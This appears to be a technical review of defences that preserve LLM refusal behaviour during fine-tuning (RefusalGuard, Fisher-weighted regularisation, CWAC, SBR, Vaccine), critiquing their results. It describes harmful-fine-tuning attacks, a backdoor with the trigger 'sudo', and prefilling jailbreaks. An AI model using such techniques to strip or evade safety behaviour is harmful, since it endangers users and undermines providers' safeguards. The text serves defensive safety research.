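RefusalGuard leaves all the model's weights frozen. It builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which learns small edits to the hidden states at chosen layers and tokens:

$$\tilde h = h + R^\top(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix $R$ has only a few rows, so $Rh$ is a short list of numbers computed from the hidden state $h$. The expression $Wh + b$ gives their replacements, and the difference is multiplied by $R^\top$ and added to $h$. Training adjusts only $R$, $W$ and $b$.

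Before training, the method extracts a refusal subspace at each edited layer $\ell$, with its directions in the columns of $B_\ell$. It then penalises the part of each edit that falls inside the subspace:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|P_\ell|}\sum_{p \in P_\ell} \big\|B_\ell^\top(\tilde h_{\ell,p} - h_{\ell,p})\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a training example and $P_\ell$ is the set of edited tokens. If the subspace is the single direction (1, 0), the penalty is zero for an edit of (0, 3) and $4\lambda$ for an edit of (2, 3).

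This penalty compares a hidden state just before and just after an edit, whereas the other drift penalties compare it with the aligned model's state. Wollschläger and colleagues' experiment suggests that an edit at an early layer, even one outside the subspace, can change the refusal components in later layers, and the penalty would not measure that change.

The form of the edit offers some protection on prompts outside the training data, because every edit is a linear combination of the rows of $R$. If training makes those rows orthogonal to the refusal subspace, no edit can have a component in that subspace, whatever the prompt. But the penalty can also be low because the edits are small on the training data, and in that case a low penalty doesn't guarantee any protection on harmful requests.

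### What ten harmful examples do to Llama

*RefusalGuard* diagnoses the damage by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten synthetic harmful examples. The table compares the original model with the last checkpoint from each of two runs that learn edits to hidden states. "Alignment" is the cosine between a harmful prompt's hidden state and its projection onto the refusal subspace. "Interference" is the share of the change indicated by the task gradient that lies inside that subspace.

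| Measure | Before | Edits, no penalty | Edits with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Length of the projection | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Subspace drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate (%) | 7 | 41 | 12 |

The two runs differ only in the penalty, so comparing them gives the paper's clearest evidence that the penalty helps. Without the penalty, layer 16 drifted the most of the five layers measured.

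The alignment figures are surprisingly high, since an alignment of 0.91 means that the subspace, with four dimensions out of 4,096, contains 83% of the hidden state's squared length. The subspace probably includes a large component that most prompts share, along with whatever drives refusal. If so, a penalty on it would be less selective than intended.

The paper also argues that training makes refusal depend on fewer of the four directions. Its evidence comes from converting each hidden state's four coordinates into shares that add up to 1. Without the penalty, the largest share rose from 0.31 to 0.53 on average, and the entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal, fell from 1.384 to 1.252. These figures can't all be right, because if the largest of four shares averages 0.53, the average entropy can be at most about 1.21.

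### RefusalGuard's safety and task results

The main experiments compare RefusalGuard with ordinary LoRA and two other defences. Circuit Breakers trains a model to divert its hidden states when it begins a harmful answer, and RepBend pushes the hidden states for safe and unsafe behaviour apart. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on ten harmful examples. The two safety columns are averages over three sets of harmful requests.

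| Method | Attack success rate (%) | Answers with the worst harm ratings (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 71.5 | 67.2 | 76.0 |
| Circuit Breakers | 23.8 | 34.2 | 73.0 |
| RepBend | 12.3 | 27.8 | 70.5 |
| RefusalGuard | 1.6 | 25.7 | 67.0 |

RefusalGuard has by far the lowest attack success rate, but it is only slightly better than RepBend on the share of answers that received the worst harm ratings. On the DirectHarm4 set, the model refused 98% of requests, yet 33% of its answers received the worst harm ratings. Either the judge rated many refusals as very harmful, or many answers began like refusals and then helped anyway. If they did help, the true failure rate would be closer to a third than to 2%.

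The table also compares RefusalGuard with methods that adapt the model differently, so the penalty may not be the only reason for its better result. RefusalGuard's attack success rate in the table is lower than the original model's 7% in the diagnosis, where RefusalGuard itself ended at 12%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

RefusalGuard scored 9 points below LoRA on GSM8K here, although neither had trained on maths. Without the original model's score, it isn't clear how much of that gap is damage from the defence. Results after training on harmless data are a better guide to its cost:

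| Training data | Attack success, LoRA (%) | Attack success, RefusalGuard (%) | Accuracy, LoRA (%) | Accuracy, RefusalGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.3 | 4.2 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 35.3 | 4.6 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0 | 5.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

A loss of about two points is modest for such a large fall in attack success. The smaller Gemma-2-2B lost 3.7 points on GSM8K. However, with RefusalGuard, about a quarter of the Llama model's answers again received the worst harm ratings. The tests also did not include a run with the edits but without the penalty.

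### Weighting the directions in guard models

A company that adapts a chatbot to medicine might also use medical text to fine-tune the guard model that screens requests to the chatbot. Hossain and colleagues designed their defence, Fisher-weighted subspace regularisation, for this situation.

The subspace at a layer is spanned by the 32 directions in which a combined set of vectors varies most. The set contains the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, each with its group's mean subtracted, and 32 copies of the difference between the two means, each multiplied by five. The copies ensure that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts ranks near the top.

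With these directions in the columns of $U_\ell$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}_x \sum_\ell \big\|f_\ell \odot U_\ell^\top \Delta h_\ell(x)\big\|^2$$

where $x$ is one of the provider's own harmful or harmless prompts and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The vector $f_\ell$ gives each direction $u_j$ its own weight:

$$f_j = \frac{k F_j}{\sum_i F_i}, \qquad F_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(u_j^\top h(x))^2\big]$$

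Suppose two directions have average squared coordinates of 9 and 1. Their weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The penalty squares these weights, so it is 81 times as large for movement along the first direction as for the same movement along the second.

Fisher information normally measures how sensitive a model's output probabilities are to a change, and calculating it requires gradients. This formula uses no gradients and measures only how large the hidden states are along each direction, so it may give the most protection to directions that have little to do with the model's decision.

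The penalty weight also adapts during training. Every 20 steps, the method computes the cosine $s_t$ between the gradients of the task loss and the penalty, then updates

$$\lambda_t = 0.95\,\lambda_{t-1} + 0.05\,\lambda_{t-1}\big(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_t\big)$$

with limits that keep the new value in the last term between 0.0001 and 1. If the gradients oppose each other, $s_t$ is negative and the penalty gets stronger. In these experiments it can hardly have mattered. Three passes through 2,000 examples in batches of 32 take about 190 steps, which allows nine updates of at most 2.5% each. Starting from 0.1, the weight must have ended between about 0.08 and 0.125. Even if each smaller batch of eight counted as a step, it would have stayed between 0.04 and 0.25.

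### Collapse and recovery in Granite Guardian

After harmless fine-tuning, IBM's Granite Guardian went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none. All 20 of its answers were ambiguous, neither refusing nor complying, and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as incoherent and off-topic. They attribute the collapse to specialisation, because a guard model may concentrate its safety behaviour in a few directions that fine-tuning can easily disrupt.

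With the penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of 20 prompts (75%). This result may reveal little about refusal itself, because the zeros in the collapsed model's measurements suggest a numerical fault, and the penalty may have helped by preventing it. The extent of the recovery is also unclear. In one measurement, the distance between the average harmful and harmless states fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after fine-tuning, but was 11.36 with the penalty, a recovery of 93%. In Hossain and colleagues' plot of the hidden states, the corresponding distances are 20.39, 0.04 and 2.80, a recovery of 14%, though the plot may show only part of those states.

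The penalty also raised refusal rates after fine-tuning, from 15% to 25% for LlamaGuard-3 and from 5% to 20% for WildGuard. But LlamaGuard-3 refused only 5% of the harmful prompts before fine-tuning, and 90% of its answers were ambiguous. A search for refusal phrases suits chatbots, but it may miss the short labels that a guard model gives.

In a larger test on four sets of harmful prompts, LlamaGuard-3 judged WildGuard's answers. The attack success rate was 9.2% before fine-tuning, 17.1% after fine-tuning without the penalty and 3.6% after fine-tuning with it. Hossain and colleagues argue that the penalty made the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts sharper than in the original model. They report that the distance between the two groups grew from 37.1 to 62.7, but in their main table it shrinks from 11.03 to 8.64. In the 20-prompt test, 80% of the defended WildGuard's answers were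 ambiguous, so many of its answers may have been harmless without being refusals.

The penalty uses only 38 harmful prompts, which may leave gaps in its protection. The WildGuard attack success rate for physical harm was zero before and after ordinary fine-tuning, but 10% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Hossain and colleagues attribute the increase to a lack of physical-harm prompts in the set, though it may come from a single answer.

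The results don't include accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so the penalty may have preserved safety partly by preventing the models from learning the task. They also don't include a run with equal weights on all 32 directions, which would test whether the Fisher weighting helps.

### Sparse autoencoders

A direction in hidden-state space often mixes several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features from a much longer list, with nearly all the features at zero for any given input. The version that Peng and colleagues use is

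$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

The encoder scores every feature, TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from the scores that remain. Training minimises the squared error $\|h - \hat h\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and researchers infer what a feature represents by examining the texts that activate it.

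*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses sparse autoencoders to find features related to refusal. For each category of refusal, it ranks features by how much more often they are active on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on harmless prompts that it answers. Adding the average direction of the top ten features made Gemma and Llama models refuse more, while random features had a much weaker effect. A small set of features recurred across categories, and a larger number were specific to particular kinds of refusal, such as disclaimers about legal advice. Protecting the right features might therefore preserve several kinds of refusal.

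### How CWAC works

Coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) combines a penalty on selected features with a restriction on the weights. Peng and colleagues argue that neither is enough alone.

They train the sparse autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 30% from general web text and 70% from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses. They then choose 100 features from the harmful prompts and record their values in the aligned model. During fine-tuning, the loss adds the squared change in those values on a batch of $B$ harmful prompts:

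$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big\|z_b^{\text{current}} - z_b^{\text{aligned}}\big\|^2$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$. A feature that is active on refused prompts may represent the topic of the request, not the decision to refuse. Peng and colleagues don't test whether changing their 100 features changes refusals.

TopK also limits the penalty's ability to restore features. Once drift pushes a feature out of the top $K$, small changes to the hidden state leave its value at zero. The penalty still counts the missing feature but provides no gradient to bring it back.

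The restriction on the weights applies to the matrix $W$ that produces the output of the small network in a layer. Peng and colleagues run the aligned model on harmful prompts and collect the inputs to $W$ as the columns of a matrix $X$. They want a weight change $\Delta W$ for which

$$(W + \Delta W)X = WX, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \Delta W\,X = 0$$

so that the layer treats those inputs as before. To find such changes, they compute $XX^\top$, keep the directions in which it is close to zero, and form the matrix $\Pi$ that projects onto them. Training then replaces each gradient $G$ of $W$ with $G\Pi$. If all the harmful inputs lay along (1, 0), for example, the projection would allow only changes that act on inputs along (0, 1).

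The guarantee holds only for the inputs collected before training. The rest of the model keeps changing, so the same harmful prompts can later produce different inputs to $W$. The optimiser may also break the guarantee. AdamW, which the experiments use, rescales each gradient entry separately. If the code projects the gradient before this step, the final weight change can leave the permitted subspace.

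Training the autoencoder takes about 6.5 hours on one GPU, and computing the projections takes 18 minutes for Llama-2-7B. The provider can reuse both for later runs on the same model. Fine-tuning itself takes less than 10% longer.

### CWAC's results

The main tests fine-tune all the weights on 5,000 harmless examples. Each cell in the table gives the harmful score, then fine-tuning accuracy, both averaged over three tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news articles and solving GSM8K problems.

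| Model | No defence | CWAC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.45 / 85.04 | 10.81 / 85.12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.03 / 87.16 | 9.77 / 87.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.45 / 85.75 | 24.22 / 85.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.23 / 90.74 | 10.05 / 91.59 |

Accuracy stayed about the same while harmful scores fell sharply. The best of five other defences reached 18.88 on Llama-2-7B and 33.70 on Mistral-7B.

Some of the other accuracy results are suspicious. On medical questions, Mistral-7B scored 64.53% with no defence and 90.72% with CWAC. There is no obvious reason for a constraint meant to preserve refusals to improve medical accuracy, so the 26-point gain suggests a problem with the undefended run. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B also scored at least 10 points higher with CWAC at every ratio of harmful examples tested.

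CWAC still helps when some of the user's data is harmful, but it helps less as the harmful share rises. These are the harmful scores for Llama-2-7B on SST-2, with accuracy between 92% and 95% throughout. AsFT, the strongest of the other defences in this test, restricts weight updates to directions it identifies as safe.

| Harmful share of the data | No defence | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.70 | 38.50 | 10.50 |
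| 10% | 78.92 | 39.90 | 20.03 |
| 20% | 74.90 | 43.60 | 22.57 |
| 50% | 82.02 | 45.82 | 30.78 |

The paper's reported averages are lower than the averages of these rows, perhaps because the reported ones include a run on only harmless data. With 50% harmful data, CWAC's harmful score was about three times its score with 5%, but still far below the undefended model's.

A high learning rate weakens the defence more. Peng and colleagues varied the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ over five passes through the data. As the rate approached $10^{-4}$, the harmful score rose from 35 to 68 with CWAC and from 53 to 80 without a defence. CWAC still failed to protect refusals at a score of 68, though they call it stable because both AsFT and the undefended model ended higher.

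### The feature penalty without the weight restriction

Peng and colleagues also tested each half of CWAC separately. Each cell again gives the harmful score and accuracy, averaged over the same three tasks.

| Model | No defence | Feature penalty only | Weight restriction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.15 / 82.79 | 19.57 / 82.91 | 14.49 / 80.11 | 12.75 / 84.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.24 / 84.44 | 19.69 / 80.45 | 17.11 / 81.04 | 10.89 / 85.89 |
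| Mistral-7B | 64.78 / 83.93 | 31.89 / 82.15 | 19.25 / 82.16 | 23.82 / 86.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.74 / 84.97 | 19.97 / 82.51 | 17.01 / 82.79 | 10.07 / 87.67 |

The feature penalty, which limits drift in hidden states, reduces harm substantially on its own, but the weight restriction reduces it more in all four models. Combining them gives the lowest harmful score in three models. In the fourth, Mistral-7B, adding the feature penalty to the weight restriction raised the score from 19.25 to 23.82.

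In three of the models, each half of CWAC alone lowered accuracy, but the two together raised it above the undefended model's. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B scored about 61% with the feature penalty, 62% with the weight restriction and 72% with both. This is hard to explain, because two restrictions should not normally let a model learn more than either one alone. The undefended Llama-3-8B also has a harmful score of 52.24 in this comparison and 66.03 in the main results, which suggests that scores vary considerably between runs. Differences of a few points between the versions are therefore weak evidence that the halves complement each other.

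## Anchoring the final hidden state on harmful prompts

Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), which Lu and colleagues published in May 2026, holds a single hidden state in place on a few harmful prompts. The model chooses the first token of its answer from this state. In their tests, SBR kept harmful scores near 6 after fine-tuning that took undefended models to about 70. It is less clear why SBR works so well, because this state does not directly affect anything after the first token.

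### The algorithm

The provider picks a few anchor prompts that don't appear in the user's data and stores the aligned model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of each prompt $x'_k$. The fine-tuning loss then includes the average squared distance from those stored states:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\|h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\text{aligned}}(x'_k)\big\|^2$$

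The main experiments use $K = 8$ anchors and $\lambda = 50$. The provider doesn't have to write refusals for the anchors, and once the provider has stored the frozen model's states, training no longer requires that copy of the model. Eight anchors increase computation by about 7%, and 16 or more increase it by 18% to 39%.

Lu and colleagues draw the anchors at random from a pool of 24 questions, such as how to launder money or make a homemade bomb. The algorithm doesn't check that the aligned model refuses the questions it draws. One question in the pool asks for the easiest way to put a horse out of its misery, which a model might reasonably answer. If the aligned model did answer it, the penalty would preserve the start of that answer instead of a refusal.

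### Why they hold the last layer

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final hidden state with that token's fixed output vector. Suppose that the aligned model would start a refusal with "I", and that a compliant answer would start with "Sure". If fine-tuning moves the final state by $\Delta h$, the gap between the two scores changes by at most

$$\big|(w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}})^\top \Delta h\big| \le \|w_{\text{I}} - w_{\text{Sure}}\|\,\|\Delta h\|$$

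If "I" scores 6 higher than "Sure" and their output vectors are 1.5 apart, the final hidden state must move a distance of at least 4 before "Sure" can overtake "I". No layers come after this state to change the scores. A penalty on an earlier layer doesn't guarantee a minimum distance, because fine-tuning can change how the remaining layers turn the same state into scores.

The limit depends on the output vectors staying fixed, as they did in these experiments. Training that also changed them could raise the score of "Sure" without moving the hidden state. The limit also applies only to the anchor prompts, so experiments are needed to show whether the model still refuses other harmful requests.

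### The main test

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four tasks, usually with 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. Training ran for 20 passes through the data, or about 625 steps. They compared SBR with four other defences:

- Lisa limits how far the weights move.
- Vaccine trains the model in advance to withstand drift.
- Booster weakens learning along harmful gradient directions.
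- DeepAlign limits changes in the probabilities of the first few answer tokens.

Each cell shows the harmful score, then fine-tuning accuracy. For AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, accuracy is how often the model's answers beat another model's.

| Method | Film reviews | News | Maths | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.8 / 94.6 | 69.7 / 91.0 | 71.1 / 82.8 | 74.2 / 43.9 | 70.70 / 78.07 |
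| DeepAlign | 25.9 / 93.1 | 30.1 / 89.4 | 20.7 / 88.0 | 23.7 / 33.6 | 25.10 / 76.04 |
| Lisa | 52.5 / 94.3 | 58.7 / 89.6 | 40.4 / 72.2 | 58.2 / 37.9 | 52.45 / 73.50 |
| Booster | 59.8 / 92.9 | 63.7 / 89.8 | 71.5 / 76.2 | 54.3 / 35.8 | 62.33 / 73.66 |
| Vaccine | 61.4 / 92.6 | 61.5 / 89.3 | 64.3 / 75.1 | 62.9 / 36.4 | 62.53 / 73.34 |
| SBR | 5.8 / 94.2 | 5.1 / 90.1 | 5.6 / 82.6 | 6.2 / 45.8 | 5.68 / 78.17 |

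SBR was by far the safest on every task, and its average accuracy matched that of ordinary fine-tuning. Its harmful score may be close to the lowest possible, since the classifier wrongly flags some harmless answers. The small gain on AlpacaEval means little because the test has only 105 instructions. In a longer run of 50 passes, SBR kept its harmful score low, while the scores of several other defences rose above 30 within the first 10 passes.

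Lu and colleagues cite LDIFS, the most obvious rival, but leave it out of their comparison. In *Jailbreak to Protect*, Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested LDIFS in a similar setting, with 1,000 examples and 10% harmful data but only two or three passes. On Llama-3-8B, it cut the harmful score from 75.2 to 16.4 and raised maths accuracy by 5 points, but lowered accuracy at classifying news from 87.8% to 72.5%. It cut the harmful score from 59.1 to 4.1 on Gemma-2-9B, but only from 72.2 to 71.0 on Qwen3-4B. LDIFS also made training take 1.8 times as long.

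A penalty on the whole hidden state can protect some models even when it acts on the user's own data. But when Ham and colleagues raised the penalty weight from 0.01 to 1, Llama's harmful score rose from 17.2 to 74.6, about the same as with no defence. A stronger penalty should restrain the model more, so either training became unstable or the code doesn't match the formula. A direct comparison with SBR, over 20 passes, would show how much anchoring the final hidden state on harmful prompts adds.

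### Other models and more harmful data

Lu and colleagues repeated the film-review test on two more models and raised the harmful share to 30%. The table gives the harmful score with SBR, then without a defence.

| Model | 5% harmful | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 / 67.9 | 5.8 / 67.8 | 8.2 / 71.9 | 7.3 / 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.4 / 66.5 | 6.3 / 68.7 | 6.5 / 70.1 | 6.2 / 70.5 |
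| Gemma-1.1-7B | 4.2 / 58.1 | 6.8 / 71.2 | 7.8 / 70.3 | 10.3 / 70.6 |

The scores rise only slightly as the harmful share grows, and average accuracy is within a point of ordinary fine-tuning in all three models. A provider could face a harmful share well above 30%, since a user could upload only harmful examples. Ham and colleagues tested LDIFS in that case, and it still kept Llama-3-8B's score down to 17.6.

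Some of the figures for the other defences are unreliable. Vaccine's harmful scores on Qwen are identical to its scores on Llama at three of the four harmful shares. The reported average is also identical, although it doesn't match the four Qwen scores. This looks like a copying error. It doesn't affect SBR's results, but it makes the comparison with Vaccine on Qwen unusable.

### The backdoor test

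In a backdoor attack, the user trains the model to behave normally unless a prompt contains a secret trigger. Lu and colleagues used the word "sudo" at the end of the prompt as the trigger. Half of the harmful training questions had the trigger and a harmful answer, and the other half had a refusal and no trigger.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's harmful score was 3.2 without the trigger and 65.7 with it. With SBR, the scores were 1.8 and 4.7. The next best defence, DeepAlign, had a score of 16.9 with the trigger. SBR lowered film-review accuracy from 93.8% to 92.9%.

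This result is surprisingly good, because the anchor prompts in the published pool don't contain the trigger. A model could keep the hidden states for those prompts unchanged and still learn to comply whenever a prompt contains "sudo", without increasing the penalty. Perhaps the model would have to become more compliant in general before it learned to distinguish prompts with the trigger from those without it, and the penalty blocks that first stage. Tests with other triggers and longer training would help show whether the protection is reliable.

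### Holding an earlier layer instead

To check that the last layer matters, Lu and colleagues applied the penalty to one layer at a time on Llama-3.1-8B. Applying it to layer 2 gave a harmful score of 76.8, higher than the 67.8 with no defence. The score fell gradually as they moved the penalty deeper, reaching 55.9 at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8 at layer 32, the last layer.

They explain that the layers after the penalty can rebuild a harmful answer, and that this gets harder as fewer layers remain. Attention probably helps, because the penalty constrains only the last token of each prompt, so later layers can still bring in changed information from the tokens before it. When the penalty is applied at the last layer, there are no later layers to do either.

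The drop between layers 30 and 32 fits this account well, but differences in the size of the penalty may explain some of it. Hidden states differ in scale between layers, so the same relative movement can produce a much smaller squared distance at an early layer. If the penalty weight was the same for every layer, the penalty may have barely constrained some of the earlier ones. Reporting how far each penalised state moved would show whether the penalty was too weak to hold it in place, or whether fine-tuning weakened refusals even though the state stayed close to its original value.

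ProCon, by contrast, worked better with its penalty applied to all layers than to the last one alone. This doesn't contradict SBR's result, because the two penalties differ in many other ways, but the best choice of layers may depend on the rest of the design.

### Why one anchor may be enough

A single anchor cut the harmful score on the film-review task from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues repeated the test three times for each number of anchors, choosing anchors at random from the pool, and found that the choice of questions made little difference. They chose eight anchors because that number gave the best accuracy with little extra overhead.

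To explain this, they used the bomb question as the anchor and measured how far other prompts' final hidden states were from its hidden state in the aligned model. The average squared distance was about 2.5 for 100 harmful questions and 6.8 for 100 film-review prompts. They conclude that harmful requests form a tight cluster, so keeping one point in place also keeps its neighbours in place, while harmless prompts are too far away for the penalty to affect them. A plot made after fine-tuning with SBR shows the harmful questions still close to the anchor.

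The cluster is looser than those figures suggest, because they are squared distances. Taking square roots puts the harmful questions, on average, roughly 60% as far from the anchor as the film reviews. The two sets of prompts also differ in format as well as harmfulness. The harmful prompts are short questions, like the anchor, while the harmless ones all ask for the sentiment of a film review. Harmless questions of the same form, such as how to make a homemade candle, might lie just as close to the anchor.

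Two states that are close before training won't necessarily move together, because fine-tuning changes the function that produces them and could in principle move one without the other. A simpler explanation of the penalty's effect is that the easiest way to learn 100 harmful answers is a general shift towards compliance. The penalty would block that shift because it would also move the anchor, so the model would have to learn each exception separately. This explanation fits the evidence that a few shared directions control much of refusal, but Lu and colleagues don't test it against their own.

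The anchors, the attack data and the test questions also resemble one another. For example, the attack data includes a question about the cheapest and easiest way to make a bomb, which is nearly the same as one of the anchors. A separate test would be needed to show whether the method preserves refusals of long, indirect or foreign-language requests.

### What protects the rest of the answer

The main weakness in the argument is that the final hidden state at the end of the prompt fixes only the first answer token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is a product over its tokens:

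$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\pi_\theta(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2)\cdots$$

SBR holds the first factor on the anchor prompts. To choose the second token, the model computes a new final state, which the penalty doesn't include. This computation doesn't use the held state, because attention in each layer reads the states that enter that layer, and the last layer's output isn't passed to another layer. The held state can therefore influence the rest of the answer only through the choice of the first token.

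That choice often matters a great deal because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B without safety training. They gave the models refusals and harmful answers to 256 harmful instructions and recorded the probability of each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off. They argue that safety training therefore mainly changes the opening of an answer, since the model needs little further training to complete a refusal.

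A single token is weak protection, however, because a response that begins with "I" could still become "I can help with that". When Qi and colleagues forced refusal openings on a version of Llama-2-7B without refusal training, shortening the opening from "I apologize, but I cannot" to "I apologize" raised the share of harmful answers from 2.1% to 14.4%. That model had not first been fine-tuned on harmful answers, whereas SBR's task loss still trains the model to produce every token of the harmful examples. The model may therefore learn to continue harmful answers that it rarely begins.

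The classifier judged complete answers, not just their openings, so the low harmful scores show that this seldom caused trouble in ordinary use. Something must therefore have protected the later tokens. The model may have tended to continue a refusal once it had started one, or the penalty may have restrained weights that the model also uses for the rest of the answer. Lu and colleagues don't measure how the probabilities of later tokens changed, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

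A good test would be a prefilling attack, in which someone supplies the first few words of a harmful answer and lets the model carry on. Qi and colleagues found that prefilling five tokens raised the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat to 42.1%, and 40 tokens to 57.0%, without any fine-tuning. If an SBR model did much worse than its aligned original under the same attack, fine-tuning must have weakened the protection beyond the first token. Lu and colleagues state that SBR doesn't directly address jailbreaks at the time of use, and they report no prefilling test. A provider can refuse to let users prefill answers, but other jailbreaks also work by getting the model to start with a compliant phrase.

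Even a longer protected opening may not be enough. When Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal, the model often continued with the harmful answer, even when a long stretch of refusal came before the passage. The attack requires control over the model's output, so it is less of a concern for hosted services than for models with public weights.

DeepAlign covers more of the answer, using an objective from Qi and colleagues that strongly limits changes in the probabilities of the first five tokens and weakly limits the rest. In their own tests, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples gave an attack success rate of 88.9% without this limit and 4.6% with it. Yet DeepAlign did worse than SBR in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, perhaps partly because it acts on the user's examples instead of separate prompts. The two ideas could be combined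 by limiting drift in the final hidden state at each of the first several tokens of the aligned model's refusals to the anchor prompts. *HARC* (2026), a safety-training method, also works on both the prompt and the response, by coupling the directions for harmfulness and refusal across the two.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

If anchoring one harmful prompt preserves refusals on many others, it might also make the model refuse harmless prompts that look similar. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives some reason for concern. It finds that hidden states at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful. Hidden states at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, cluster by whether the model will refuse, so harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses are grouped with the harmful ones. SBR applies its penalty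 at this second position.

SBR therefore seems to preserve a decision to refuse more than a judgement about harm. It could preserve mistaken refusals that the aligned model already makes. It would not necessarily create new ones, because its target is the aligned model's hidden state, and harmless requests that the model accepts start out in a different cluster.

Ordinary safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. Xue and colleagues rewrote harmful training questions to remove the harmful intent, so that a request to break into a filing cabinet became one to open it legally. Before safety training, an uncensored Llama-3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions, it refused 71.4%, and it still refused 45.4% of loose paraphrases. In a related experiment with Llama-2, the harmless prompts that the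 model refused had hidden states closer to those of the rewritten questions than the prompts it answered did. SBR doesn't train on refusals, so the effect may be much smaller, but its success with a single anchor also depends on the effect of training on one prompt carrying over to similar prompts.

The tests by Lu and colleagues can't show whether the SBR penalty adds mistaken refusals or only keeps the old ones. Film reviews, news articles and maths problems look nothing like requests for help with a crime. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence, and counts against a broad rise in refusals, but most everyday instructions are also far from the refusal boundary. XSTest, which *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses to measure over-refusal, is a suitable test. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests, and 200 unsafe ones. Running it on the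 aligned model and on models fine-tuned with and without SBR would answer the question.

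## Training a model in advance to withstand drift

A drift penalty has to run in every customer's training job. A provider could instead change the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage, without changing customers' runs. This would require extra computation only once per model, but the provider would have to prepare for data it hasn't seen. Vaccine, the best-known method of this kind, has given modest protection against harmful data in several tests. In one test on harmless medical data, however, a model trained with Vaccine complied with 99% of harmful requests, far more than a model with no defence. That test probably didn't apply the method as its designers intended.

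### How Vaccine works

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine in 2024 after observing what they called harmful embedding drift. They trained Llama-2-7B to give safe answers to harmful questions, then fine-tuned it on film reviews mixed with harmful examples. They used the original safety examples to measure how far the outputs of the attention steps had moved and the alignment loss, which is the loss on the safe answers. Both were higher when the fine-tuning data contained more harmful examples.

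In a run of about 4,000 steps, drift began to rise at about step 1,000. Huang and colleagues say in one place that the alignment loss began to rise at roughly the same point, and in another that it did so after step 1,500, two and a half passes through the data later. Such a delay would fit their idea that drift eventually breaks the model's alignment. It would also mean that the hidden states can move for some time with little effect on the safe answers.

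The provider can't know in advance how a customer's data will move the hidden states, so Vaccine prepares the model for the worst small change it can find:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\text{align}}(x_i, y_i;\, \theta, \epsilon)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful question, $y_i$ is its safe answer, and $\epsilon$ is a set of vectors, one for each layer, that Vaccine adds to the outputs of the attention steps. $\rho$ limits the length of the single vector formed by joining them.

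Each training step runs the model twice on the same batch of safety examples. The first run gives $g_\ell$, the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to the attention output in layer $\ell$. The perturbation follows that gradient:

$$\epsilon_\ell = \rho\,\frac{g_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_k \|g_k\|^2}}$$

If a model had two layers with gradients of length 3 and 4, and $\rho$ were 2, the perturbations would have lengths 1.2 and 1.6. The second run adds these perturbations to the layers' outputs, and the training program updates the weights to lower the resulting loss.

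For a small perturbation, the loss in the second run is approximately

$$L_{\text{align}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\sum_k \|g_k\|^2}$$

Vaccine favours weights for which small movements of the hidden states barely affect the alignment loss. Unlike a drift penalty, it doesn't limit how far later training can move those states, and it is applied before anyone knows which way a customer's data will push them. Even so, Huang and colleagues measured less drift after Vaccine than after ordinary alignment.

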